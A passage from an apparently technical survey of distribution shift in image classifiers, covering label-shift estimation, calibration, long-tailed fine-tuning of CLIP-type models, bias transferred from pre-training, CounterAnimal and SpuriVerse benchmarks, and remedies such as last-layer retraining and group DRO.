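Dividing by 0.7 magnifies sampling error. Among 500 patients, the share flagged has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so the estimate of q has a standard error of about 3.0 points. If the model flagged 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the divisor would be only 0.1, and the standard error of the estimate would be ten times that of the share flagged. Pre-training may therefore make the new frequencies easier to estimate if it helps the model separate the classes.

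The method can also go wrong if the inputs within a class change. Suppose a new scanner lowers the share of sick patients that the model flags from 90% to 70%. The model then flags 30% of all patients. The formula estimates that 14% of patients are sick when 20% are, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled count alone.

Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed for this problem in 2002, uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. It starts with a guess at the new frequencies, usually the old ones, and repeats two steps:

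1. Correct the probabilities for every new input, using the current guess.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next guess.

For example, suppose cats and dogs were equally common in training, and the model gives each photograph either an 80% or a 20% probability of being a cat. In the new data, 65% of the photographs get the higher value. The first average is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 20% = 59%. Correcting the probabilities with that figure raises them to about 85% and 26%, which average 65%. The next two guesses are 68% and 70%, and the process converges to 75%. At that point, the corrected probabilities are 92% and 43%, which also average 75%.

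The confusion-matrix method also gives 75% here, since (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75. With real classifiers, the two estimates usually differ because EM uses the full range of probabilities and relies on their accuracy.

### Why calibration matters

EM relies on the model's probabilities being calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. Suppose the model in the last example was overconfident and output 95% and 5% when the correct values were 80% and 20%. EM would converge to 67% instead of 75%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 75%, because it uses measured error rates.

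The prior correction needs good calibration too. If the correct probability that a photograph shows a cat is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. When cats become five times as common as dogs, the correction raises the odds to 5 to 4, and the answer changes to "cat". If an overconfident model gives a probability of 5% instead, the odds start at 1 to 19. The correction raises them only to 5 to 19, so the answer is still "dog".

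Developers can recalibrate a trained model on labelled reference data. Temperature scaling, as in the earlier sorting of natural images, multiplies all the model's scores by one constant. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds an offset for each class, and vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. The offsets matter for EM because it needs correct probabilities for every class, not just the most likely one.

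Zhang and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-10. They drew new class frequencies at random, with shifts so strong that in one example four of the ten classes made up 99% of the test data. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratios between new and old frequencies, with 2,500 labelled examples for calibration. LEIP is their new estimator, and the confusion-matrix method is a regularised version.

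| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 5.27 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.07 |
| EM | 14.06 | 9.53 | 3.16 | 0.89 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 7.57 | 2.07 | 0.78 |

Simply counting predictions gave an error of 50.1. Calibration reduced EM's error by a factor of almost 16 but hardly changed the confusion-matrix method's error. The confusion-matrix method's lead without calibration is partly due to how the researchers calculated the ratios. When they divided by the actual class counts in the labelled data instead of the model's average probabilities, EM and LEIP did better than the confusion-matrix method even without calibration.

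LEIP ranks the new inputs by confidence and counts the predicted classes among the top ones, where predictions are most likely to be right. The fraction it counts equals the model's lowest recall for any class. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident. For each one, it corrects the probabilities using the current counts, takes the most likely class and adds it to the counts. Finally, it applies the resulting frequencies to all the inputs and counts the predicted classes again.

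Because LEIP counts whole answers, it needs an accurate classifier. In the example with probabilities of 80% and 20%, it would return about 65%, because none of the answers change after correction. On handwritten digits with temperature scaling, LEIP also had a larger error than EM in all nine settings, despite the paper's claim of consistent gains. Both experiments used small networks trained on the task's data, so they do not show how well any of these estimators works with fine-tuned foundation models.

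There is better evidence that such models are well calibrated. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and camera-trap images. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both reference and shifted data. A comparison of model sizes indicated that pre-training, rather than the foundation models' larger size, caused the improvement.

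Four of the eight tasks included a change in class frequencies, but always together with other changes such as a new scanner or location, so the results don't isolate the effect of label shift. Under a pure label shift, even a perfectly calibrated model becomes miscalibrated, because the correct probabilities change with the class frequencies. Good calibration on the reference data makes correcting the model's probabilities for the new frequencies more reliable, but the correction is still needed.

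Where only the class frequencies have changed, a developer should probably calibrate on reference data alone and then apply prior correction, because the correction formula assumes correct probabilities for the reference distribution. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, for single models, adding a few unrelated images of textures to the calibration data improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on reference data.

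### Learning rare classes from few examples

Even when the new frequencies are known exactly, a model cannot reliably identify a species it has barely learned to recognize. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika argued in 2019 that pre-training improves robustness, and class imbalance was among the problems they studied. Later work has focused on how to adapt a pre-trained model without losing what it learned about rare classes.

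Much of this work uses long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes have only a handful. Shi and colleagues (2024) concluded that heavy fine-tuning on such data harms CLIP, according to *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, preserved more of what CLIP had learned in pre-training. When most examples come from common classes, updating all the weights can change features that rare classes depend on, and the rare classes may have too few examples for the model to relearn them.

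Class frequencies can be very uneven in images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied 546 traps in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time*. On average, the two most common species at a trap made up about 71% of its images. Those two species had about 4,500 images between them, compared with about 49 for the two rarest.

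BioCLIP 2 is an image-text model for biology that can classify more than 800,000 species. Given a list of the species at each site, its zero-shot classifier exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 traps but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. Many sites therefore seemed to need a model adapted to local conditions.

To imitate real use, the researchers divided each trap's images into periods of about a month or longer. They trained on all the labelled images up to a given period and tested on the next. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every species the same weight. The table shows the average over 20 traps, chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracies.

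| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | 75.8% |
| Full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss | 53.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning with a balanced loss | 82.2% |
| The same, but trained on images from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 traps, from 66.0% to 11.4% at one of them. The better recipe beat the zero-shot classifier at 15 of the 20 traps but did worse at the other five, so adapting the model still risked lowering accuracy.

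The recipe addresses both weaknesses. Its balanced loss deals with the class frequencies. If z_c is the model's score for class c and n_c is the number of training images in that class, the loss uses the probability

n_c e^(z_c) / Σ_k n_k e^(z_k)

during training, and drops the counts when the model makes predictions. For two species with 2,250 and 25 images, the counts add ln 90, or 4.5, to the log-odds of the common one. The network therefore doesn't have to learn this offset itself, and its scores are suited to equal class frequencies. To limit damage to the pre-trained features, the recipe uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some layers.

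In a test where the training images came from all periods, the balanced loss and LoRA each raised accuracy by less than one percentage point when used alone, but together they raised it substantially. One explanation is that full fine-tuning still overfits the rare species when the loss is balanced, while LoRA with the ordinary loss still learns the old frequencies.

Changes in backgrounds and animal populations over time explain only part of the failure of ordinary fine-tuning. Even when Jeon and colleagues trained on images from all periods, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the zero-shot classifier at 214 of the 546 traps. With the balanced loss and LoRA, this number fell to 72.

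Adapting a model to a small amount of local data can also lower its accuracy at first. At eight traps with more than a year of images, the researchers stopped adapting the model after different fractions of the periods and tested it on all later ones. Average accuracy was 76.2% with no adaptation, 73.1% after a quarter of the periods and 77.8% after half. Each figure covers a different set of later periods, so differences in image difficulty may account for part of the change.

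Some species do not appear in the training images from a period. The balanced loss cannot help much with these, for the same reason that prior correction fails when an old frequency is zero. Jeon and colleagues instead tried adding a constant to the scores of absent and very rare species after training. This often helped, but they chose the constant using labels from the test period, which a developer would not have, so the reported gains are upper limits.

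### Imbalance inherited from pre-training

Pre-training data are imbalanced too. The web has far more pictures of dogs than of most wild animals, and an image-text model may learn the common subjects better. The class frequencies are also hard to determine, because developers often have no access to the pre-training data, and the images come with captions rather than labels for the classes of a later task.

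Chen and colleagues call imbalance in the fine-tuning data "data imbalance" and imbalance inherited through the pre-trained weights "parameter imbalance". They compared three versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pre-training data. The table shows their zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, on Places365-LT, a long-tailed dataset of scenes, with classes grouped by how common they are in the dataset's training set.

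| Model | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.6 | 38.0 | 45.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 41.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| MetaCLIP | 38.8 | 37.9 | 40.4 |

None of these classifiers had trained on Places365-LT, so its class frequencies could not have affected them. The original CLIP did nine points better on the rare classes than on the common ones, while OpenCLIP did slightly worse on the rare classes. On average, any two models differed by 10 to 12 points in their accuracy on an individual class. After fine-tuning, the difference shrank to between 3 and 4 points. This variation suggests that the pre-training data influences accuracy, although the datasets may differ in image quality and captions as well as in class frequencies.

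Generalized logit adjustment (GLA), which Zhu, Tang, Sun and Zhang proposed in 2023, estimates the inherited frequencies from the model's errors. In the account of Chen and colleagues, it takes labelled examples with balanced classes and searches for a set of frequencies q. The best q is the one for which subtracting ln q from the zero-shot scores gives the lowest loss on those examples. GLA then adjusts the fine-tuned model separately, using the known class frequencies of the fine-tuning data, and adds the two sets of scores:

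final score = (zero-shot score − ln q) + (fine-tuned score − ln fine-tuning frequency).

Suppose the estimated frequencies are 80% for dogs and 20% for cats, and the zero-shot classifier gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a dog. Dividing the odds of 7 to 3 by 4, the ratio of the two frequencies, gives 7 to 12, so the adjusted probability of "dog" is 37%. Here q is the set of offsets that best fits the labelled examples, so it would also include the effects of other problems, such as a badly worded class name.

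The adjustment improves the zero-shot classifier. On Places365-LT, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 36.6% to 40.6% on the common classes and from 45.5% to 46.6% on the rare ones, narrowing the gap. The final model benefited less, as the next table shows. ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed version of ImageNet, and all figures in the table are percentages.

| Adjusted model | ImageNet-LT, all classes | ImageNet-LT, rare classes | Places365-LT, all classes | Places365-LT, rare classes |
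|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot only | 69.3 | 68.9 | 41.3 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned only | 77.1 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Both together (GLA) | 77.4 | 74.1 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Both adjustments built into training | 77.1 | 72.0 | 51.5 | 50.9 |

Adding the zero-shot model raised overall accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points and accuracy on rare classes by about one point. Averaging two different models often improves accuracy, so some of this gain may not come from removing the inherited bias. Separating the two effects would require adding the zero-shot scores without subtracting ln q.

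Chen and colleagues also built both adjustments into the training loss, as the balanced loss does for the fine-tuning frequencies. This did no better than adjusting for the fine-tuning data alone. They conclude that changing the scores during training can correct data imbalance but not parameter imbalance. They suggest that the inherited imbalance persisted partly because the pre-trained weights stayed frozen and only a small set of added weights changed.

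A test of the features supports a distinction between correcting for class frequencies and learning the classes better. The researchers classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space, which bypasses the model's last layer. Replacing the ordinary loss with a balanced one raised this accuracy on ImageNet-LT from only 71.25% to 71.36%, and from 66.1% to 66.4% for rare classes. The balanced loss had therefore mostly improved the classifier rather than the features it uses.

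Chen and colleagues also used q to decide which classes had been rare in pre-training, and report that accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both datasets. They conclude that parameter imbalance matters more than data imbalance. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because q comes from the zero-shot model's errors on labelled examples. The model predicts classes with a low q too rarely, so we would expect low accuracy on them whatever the cause. An independent count of the pre-training images would be better evidence.

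They propose that a model may learn only part of what identifies a class that was rare in pre-training. It might recognise a dog by its head, for example, and miss dogs whose heads are hidden. Adding a constant to the score for "dog" would make the model predict dogs more often but would not teach it to recognise their bodies. Their method is meant to reduce the model's dependence on such partial features, and they report an average gain of about 1.67% per dataset.

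### How these gains fit with near-zero effective robustness

Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness under the label shift that Cohen-Wang and colleagues constructed from ImageNet. Such low effective robustness is compatible with large gains on rare classes, just as it was compatible with large worst-group gains in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

In an invented example with the same frequencies, the rare classes make up 20% of the reference data and 80% of the shifted data, and accuracy within each group of classes stays the same.

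| Model | Common classes | Rare classes | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 80% | 60% | 76.0% | 64.0% |
| Pre-trained | 88% | 72% | 84.8% | 75.2% |

Pre-training raises accuracy on the rare classes by 12 points and accuracy after the shift by 11. If models trained from scratch follow a line of slope 1 on the probit scale, one with a reference accuracy of 84.8% would score 75.2% after the shift. The pre-trained model has the same two accuracies, so its effective robustness would be zero.

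The rare classes in the constructed shift were also not very rare, with about 320 images each if the common classes kept all their images. A network trained from scratch can learn a good deal from that many, so pre-training has less of an advantage than it does for a species with a couple of dozen images.

The camera-trap and long-tailed studies also differ in that they compare ways of adapting a pre-trained model and include no baseline trained from scratch, so their gains don't estimate effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that zero-shot and partly fine-tuned models are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. A zero-shot classifier has never been fitted to the task's class frequencies. LoRA changes relatively little of the pre-trained model, and the balanced loss explicitly removes the old frequencies. But full fine-tuning with a learning rate chosen for reference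 accuracy, as in the constructed shift, favors models that use the old frequencies.

Researchers could test whether pre-training helps specifically with rare classes by applying the same prior correction to pre-trained models and models trained from scratch before comparing them. In the constructed shift, the correction would add ln 16 to the log-odds of each rare class against each common one. If the probabilities were well calibrated, this would remove the errors due to outdated frequencies from both sets of models. If pre-trained models still did better at equal reference accuracy, and their advantage grew as the number of images per rare class fell from hundreds to tens, that would be evidence that they learn rare classes better from few examples.

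## Which biases does pre-training itself bring?

A model can be biased even if its task's data has no spurious correlations, because its pre-trained weights come from other data, which may have spurious correlations of its own. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and called it "bias transfer".

Fine-tuning a linear model preserves its weights on anything absent from the fine-tuning data, a property that underlies a theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Preserving the weights helps with new inputs only if the weights are right.

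For example, suppose the pre-training photographs often showed people with dogs but never with cats. The model starts fine-tuning with a weight of −3 on the presence of a person, where positive log-odds mean "cat". The fine-tuning photographs contain no people, so the weight stays at −3. If an animal's shape gives odds of 19 to 1 that it is a cat, the log-odds are 2.94 and the probability is 95%. If a person is also in the picture, the log-odds fall to −0.06 and the model classifies the cat as a dog. A model whose weights all started at zero would still give "cat" a probability of 95%.

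Salman and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which people appeared with dogs but not with cats, then adapted it using 485 photographs of each animal, none of which included people. The adapted model was still highly sensitive to people, whether they trained only a linear probe or fine-tuned the whole network.

### A yellow square and a tennis ball

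To control the bias more precisely, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs without changing the labels. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on this altered ImageNet and adapted it to datasets that contained no squares. They then measured

attack success rate = probability that adding the square makes a correct answer wrong.

Each model was compared with one pre-trained on the unaltered ImageNet, because a square can cover part of an object and cause errors by itself. Linear probes on features learned from the altered ImageNet were more sensitive to the square on all the target datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but didn't remove it. In a test on CIFAR-10, every other architecture seemed more resistant than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, so the main results may overstate how much of a planted bias survives in other networks.

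The original model became more sensitive to the square as it was added to more of the dog images, but the adapted model's sensitivity had no clear relation to the share of images altered. Even a small share was enough for the bias to transfer. A developer who knew how common a spurious pattern was in the pre-training data therefore could not predict how much of the bias would remain after adaptation.

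Ordinary ImageNet models also pass on biases that nobody added deliberately. They tend to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a yellow circle. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class, and then pasted a yellow circle onto the test images. The fine-tuned models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of models trained from scratch stayed almost evenly spread over the ten classes. A chain-link pattern and a hat had similar effects. These tests show that the models are sensitive to such features, but they don't measure how often this sensitivity causes errors on ordinary photographs.

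The yellow circle is a new kind of input for a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, so it is an exception to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' claim that pre-training helps with new inputs. Pre-training helped with the unseen tints and flipped photographs, presumably because the models had learned something useful about them.

### When the task's data contradict the bias

Developers might try to remove an inherited bias by adding the spurious feature equally often to every class in the task's data. Salman and colleagues did this with the yellow square. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, but a linear probe kept some of it.

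A small example suggests why. Suppose dogs are coded as +1 and cats as −1, and pre-training has left a single feature, shape + 1.5 × square, where square is 1 if a square is present and 0 otherwise. If the task's images contain no squares, a linear probe can use this feature as it is. Adding a square to a cat then changes the output from −1 to +0.5, so the cat is classified as a dog. If half the images of each animal have a square, the probe with the lowest squared error is 0.64 × (feature − 0.75). A cat with a square now gets −0.16, which is correct but close to the boundary, while a cat without one gets −1.12. The probe can only rescale the feature and move the threshold, whereas full fine-tuning can remove the square from the feature. A real network has hundreds of features, so a probe may be able to cancel more of the bias by combining them.

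Even full fine-tuning on balanced data did not always remove a bias from pre-training. Salman and colleagues trained networks to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, with four old men for every old woman and four young women for every young man. They then fine-tuned the networks on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of men and women in each age class. The networks were still more sensitive to gender than those whose first training set had been balanced.

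This result is harder to reconcile with the theorem on initial weights, because the fine-tuning data included all four combinations of age and gender. Like the experiment on the colours of cats and dogs, it suggests that pre-training can affect how a network handles familiar inputs, in this case for the worse. Perhaps 20 epochs of fine-tuning were too few, or perhaps gender is harder to separate from signs of age than a yellow square is from a dog. Later work on long-tailed data similarly found that the class imbalance CLIP inherits from pre-training persists after parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

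### CounterAnimal

A zero-shot classifier gets no fine-tuning that could correct a bias inherited from pre-training. CLIP became known for its robustness on variants of ImageNet, but most of those tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test around CLIP's weaknesses in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*.

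Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 pre-trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background were labelled "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The same CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

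Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the hard group, by 9 to 30 points, while models trained only on ImageNet lost 8 to 20 points. They conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features. Effective robustness gives a fairer comparison, since the models differ in general accuracy. The last column of the table comes from a probit line fitted to their 15 ImageNet models, with accuracy on the easy group as the reference. The other figures are percentages.

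| Model | Easy | Hard | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected the photographs) | 67.1 | 37.0 | −9.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1 | 56.6 | +1.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | −3.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4 | 70.3 | −4.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.4 | 66.1 | −1.9 |
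| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 85.0 | 75.0 | +1.2 |

Of the 21 CLIP models, 19 fall below the line. Excluding the model used to select the photographs, the CLIP models average about 2.5 points below it. CLIP's disadvantage on this test is therefore real but fairly small, and it may result from how the test was built. Other CLIP models probably share many errors with the model used for selection, just as ImageNet models share the weaknesses that earlier tests targeted.

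More pre-training data helped little. For a ViT-L/14, a fivefold increase in data, from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, reduced the loss on the hard group only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. With DataComp, a more carefully filtered dataset, the loss was 9.4 points. The ImageNet line would predict most of this improvement from the DataComp model's higher accuracy on the easy group.

Wang and colleagues also examine why CLIP would learn backgrounds. CLIP's training brings the vector of an image closer to the vector of its caption, so if images with captions about polar bears usually show snow, the snow helps match image to caption. For a linear version of CLIP with one core and one spurious feature, they prove that if the spurious feature almost always agrees with the caption and is strong enough, the model misclassifies at least about half of the images in which the two disagree. When the core feature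 has a strength and standard deviation of 1, "strong enough" means at least 1.5.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on nine classes of object, where 80% of the images had a background colour specific to their class. Using CLIP's own image-text objective gave no real advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour.

### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds?

The hard photographs might be hard for other reasons. A vulture in a tree may be smaller, partly hidden or in an unusual pose, and selecting photographs by accuracy would pick up these differences too.

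Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to cut out each object, placed it on grey and cropped the image around it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, whereas it should have disappeared if backgrounds alone explained it. They used the true label to choose the animal's cut-out, but a method without labels gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Cropping also enlarges small animals, so removing the backgrounds may not account for all of the 6.5-point reduction.

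In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attribute even less to backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP's attention, and measures how much the match with the predicted class weakens. They count an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lie mainly in the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

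This method probably underestimates the influence of backgrounds. Suppose a polar bear's shape is ambiguous, and snow would have led CLIP to the right answer. On grass, CLIP may choose another kind of bear because of the shape. The patches behind that wrong answer lie on the animal, so the method does not count the error as background-driven, although a snowy background would have prevented it. Together, the two studies suggest that backgrounds cause a substantial part of the gap but less than half. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal's two groups as typical and atypical backgrounds, so a performance drop between them will overstate how much a model relies on the background.

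Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 24 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs, and 15.6% of its errors were background-driven. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Making the object smaller roughly doubled the share of errors that were background-driven in most of the 18 CLIP and SigLIP models tested. Larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have a smaller share of these errors. The edited images may contain artefacts, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

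### Zero-shot results on Waterbirds

CLIP's zero-shot classifier is not trained on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background there must come from pre-training. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), an OpenAI CLIP model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

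Rubinstein and colleagues report zero-shot worst-group accuracies of 72.9% for CLIP with a ResNet-50 and 83.6% with a ViT-L/14, whereas Zaazou and Thomas reported only 51.3% for CLIP. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, and the wording of the class descriptions may too. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, worst-group accuracies rose to 92.5% and 96.0%, which is fairly direct evidence that CLIP had learned to associate birds with their surroundings. However, choosing the cut-outs with the true labels raises these figures. When the cut-outs were chosen without labels, the ViT-L/14 reached only 86.8%.

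### Ambiguous words and text in images

Class descriptions can cause errors, for example because "crane" may mean a bird or a machine. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for such problems by splitting CLIP's image vectors into thousands of components, most of which are inactive for any one image. They calculated how much each component contributed to a match between image and text. They inspected cases by hand when an image from outside a class matched the class strongly and a component's contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level for that class.

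Researchers found more than 220 failures of four kinds: ambiguous words, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text that appears in the image, and spurious visual features. They then compared how well CLIP and linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors separated true members of a class from these misleading images. CLIP was more robust than the linear classifiers to spurious visual features, but did much worse with ambiguous words and text in images. Larger models did better. Beginning the description with a phrase such as "an image of" helped more with text in images than with ambiguous words.

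The comparison partly reflects where the misleading images came from. They included 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet. The linear classifiers could learn such features directly because they had trained on image vectors with class labels. A classifier trained on labelled images also never has to interpret the word "crane". As with CounterAnimal, each kind of model makes more of the errors typical of its own training.

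A linear classifier can turn a harmless part of the pre-trained features into a harmful shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained one to detect melanoma using features from a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. One influential component represented a red hue in the background, which the classifier associated with lesions other than melanoma. When the researchers increased the red in the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

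### Spurious cues in models that answer questions

Larger vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. Nobody can list all the correlations in their training data, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* looks for spurious ones by examining model errors. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks incorrectly. It then identified 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a spurious cue, and human annotators accepted 194 of those. An example of such a cue is a person holding an umbrella, which leads a model to answer that it is raining although the sun is visible.

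For each accepted error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the cases in which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. This left 124 patterns, each with the original image and ten synthetic ones that contain the cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 15 models tested. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

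| Model | Original images with the cue | Synthetic images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original images. GPT-4o's score means little, because it had already got every one of these images wrong. The other models' scores show that models from different companies make many of the same errors. o3, the most accurate model on ordinary questions, was not the best on either set with the cue. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current ones.

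Asking the models to reason step by step helped little or not at all on the original images. Warning them about spurious features and asking them to describe any before answering helped more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, where "cue" means the original images of the held-out patterns.

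| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, cue | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, cue | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original images with the cue | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic images with the cue | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Each test covered only about 25 held-out patterns, but gains of around 40 points are too large to be chance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models learned a general ability to ignore dominant cues. It also suggests that part of their ordinary accuracy had depended on such cues, which would explain why that accuracy fell.

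A less favourable explanation is that the models may have learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most obvious cue, because that cue always points to a wrong answer in the synthetic training images. This would itself be a dataset bias. It would work on new patterns of the same kind but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The results fit both explanations. Testing the fine-tuned models on images where a strong cue points to the correct answer would help to distinguish them, because a model that had learned to weigh the whole scene should still answer correctly.

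## What must be added when pre-training leaves the bias in place?

To stop a fine-tuned model from relying on a bias in its data, a developer has to change the data, the loss or the finished model. Many remedies need group labels, which record the class and the spurious feature of each example. Others need a few carefully made images, or an assumption about how the spurious feature appears in the model.

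### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

A network that relies on a spurious feature has often learned the core feature too. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* takes advantage of this in a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train or fine-tune the model on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
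3. From held-out data with group labels, draw a random subset with equal numbers from each group, and train a new last layer on it.
4. Repeat this with other subsets and average the resulting layers.

In the cats-and-dogs example, a balanced subset has as many outdoor cats as indoor ones. The setting then contributes ln 1 = 0 to the log-odds instead of ln 9, while shape still contributes ln 4. A last layer fitted to this subset therefore relies on shape.

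DFR needs little data because it retrains few weights. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists 133 images in the smallest group of the Waterbirds validation set and 182 in the smallest group of CelebA's. A subset balanced across the four groups therefore has at most 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA.

DFR requires the developer to know the spurious feature in advance and have data labelled for it. It fails if the frozen layers do not represent the core feature, because a new last layer can only reweight existing features.

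### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and co-authors proposed in 2020, uses group labels throughout training. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises

the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The algorithm gives each group a weight. At every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, with η = 0.1. The harder group has 52.5% of the weight after one step and would have 88% after 20 steps if the losses stayed the same.

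Like other ways of weighting groups, group DRO stops working if the network memorises its training data, so it needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights. It can also give too much weight to a group with many wrong labels, because that group's loss stays high.

A simpler option is to balance the groups. A developer can discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest, but this would leave only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Alternatively, the developer can sample small groups more often during training. Each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land would then appear about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, so the model would be more likely to memorise them.

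### Balancing the classes when groups are unknown

Developers always have class labels, so they can balance the classes without knowing the spurious feature. Unlike the correction for changed class frequencies described earlier, this is done during training and can change which features the model learns to use. LaBonte and colleagues compared three methods:

- Subsetting discards examples at random from the larger class until the classes are equal.
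- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples from the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

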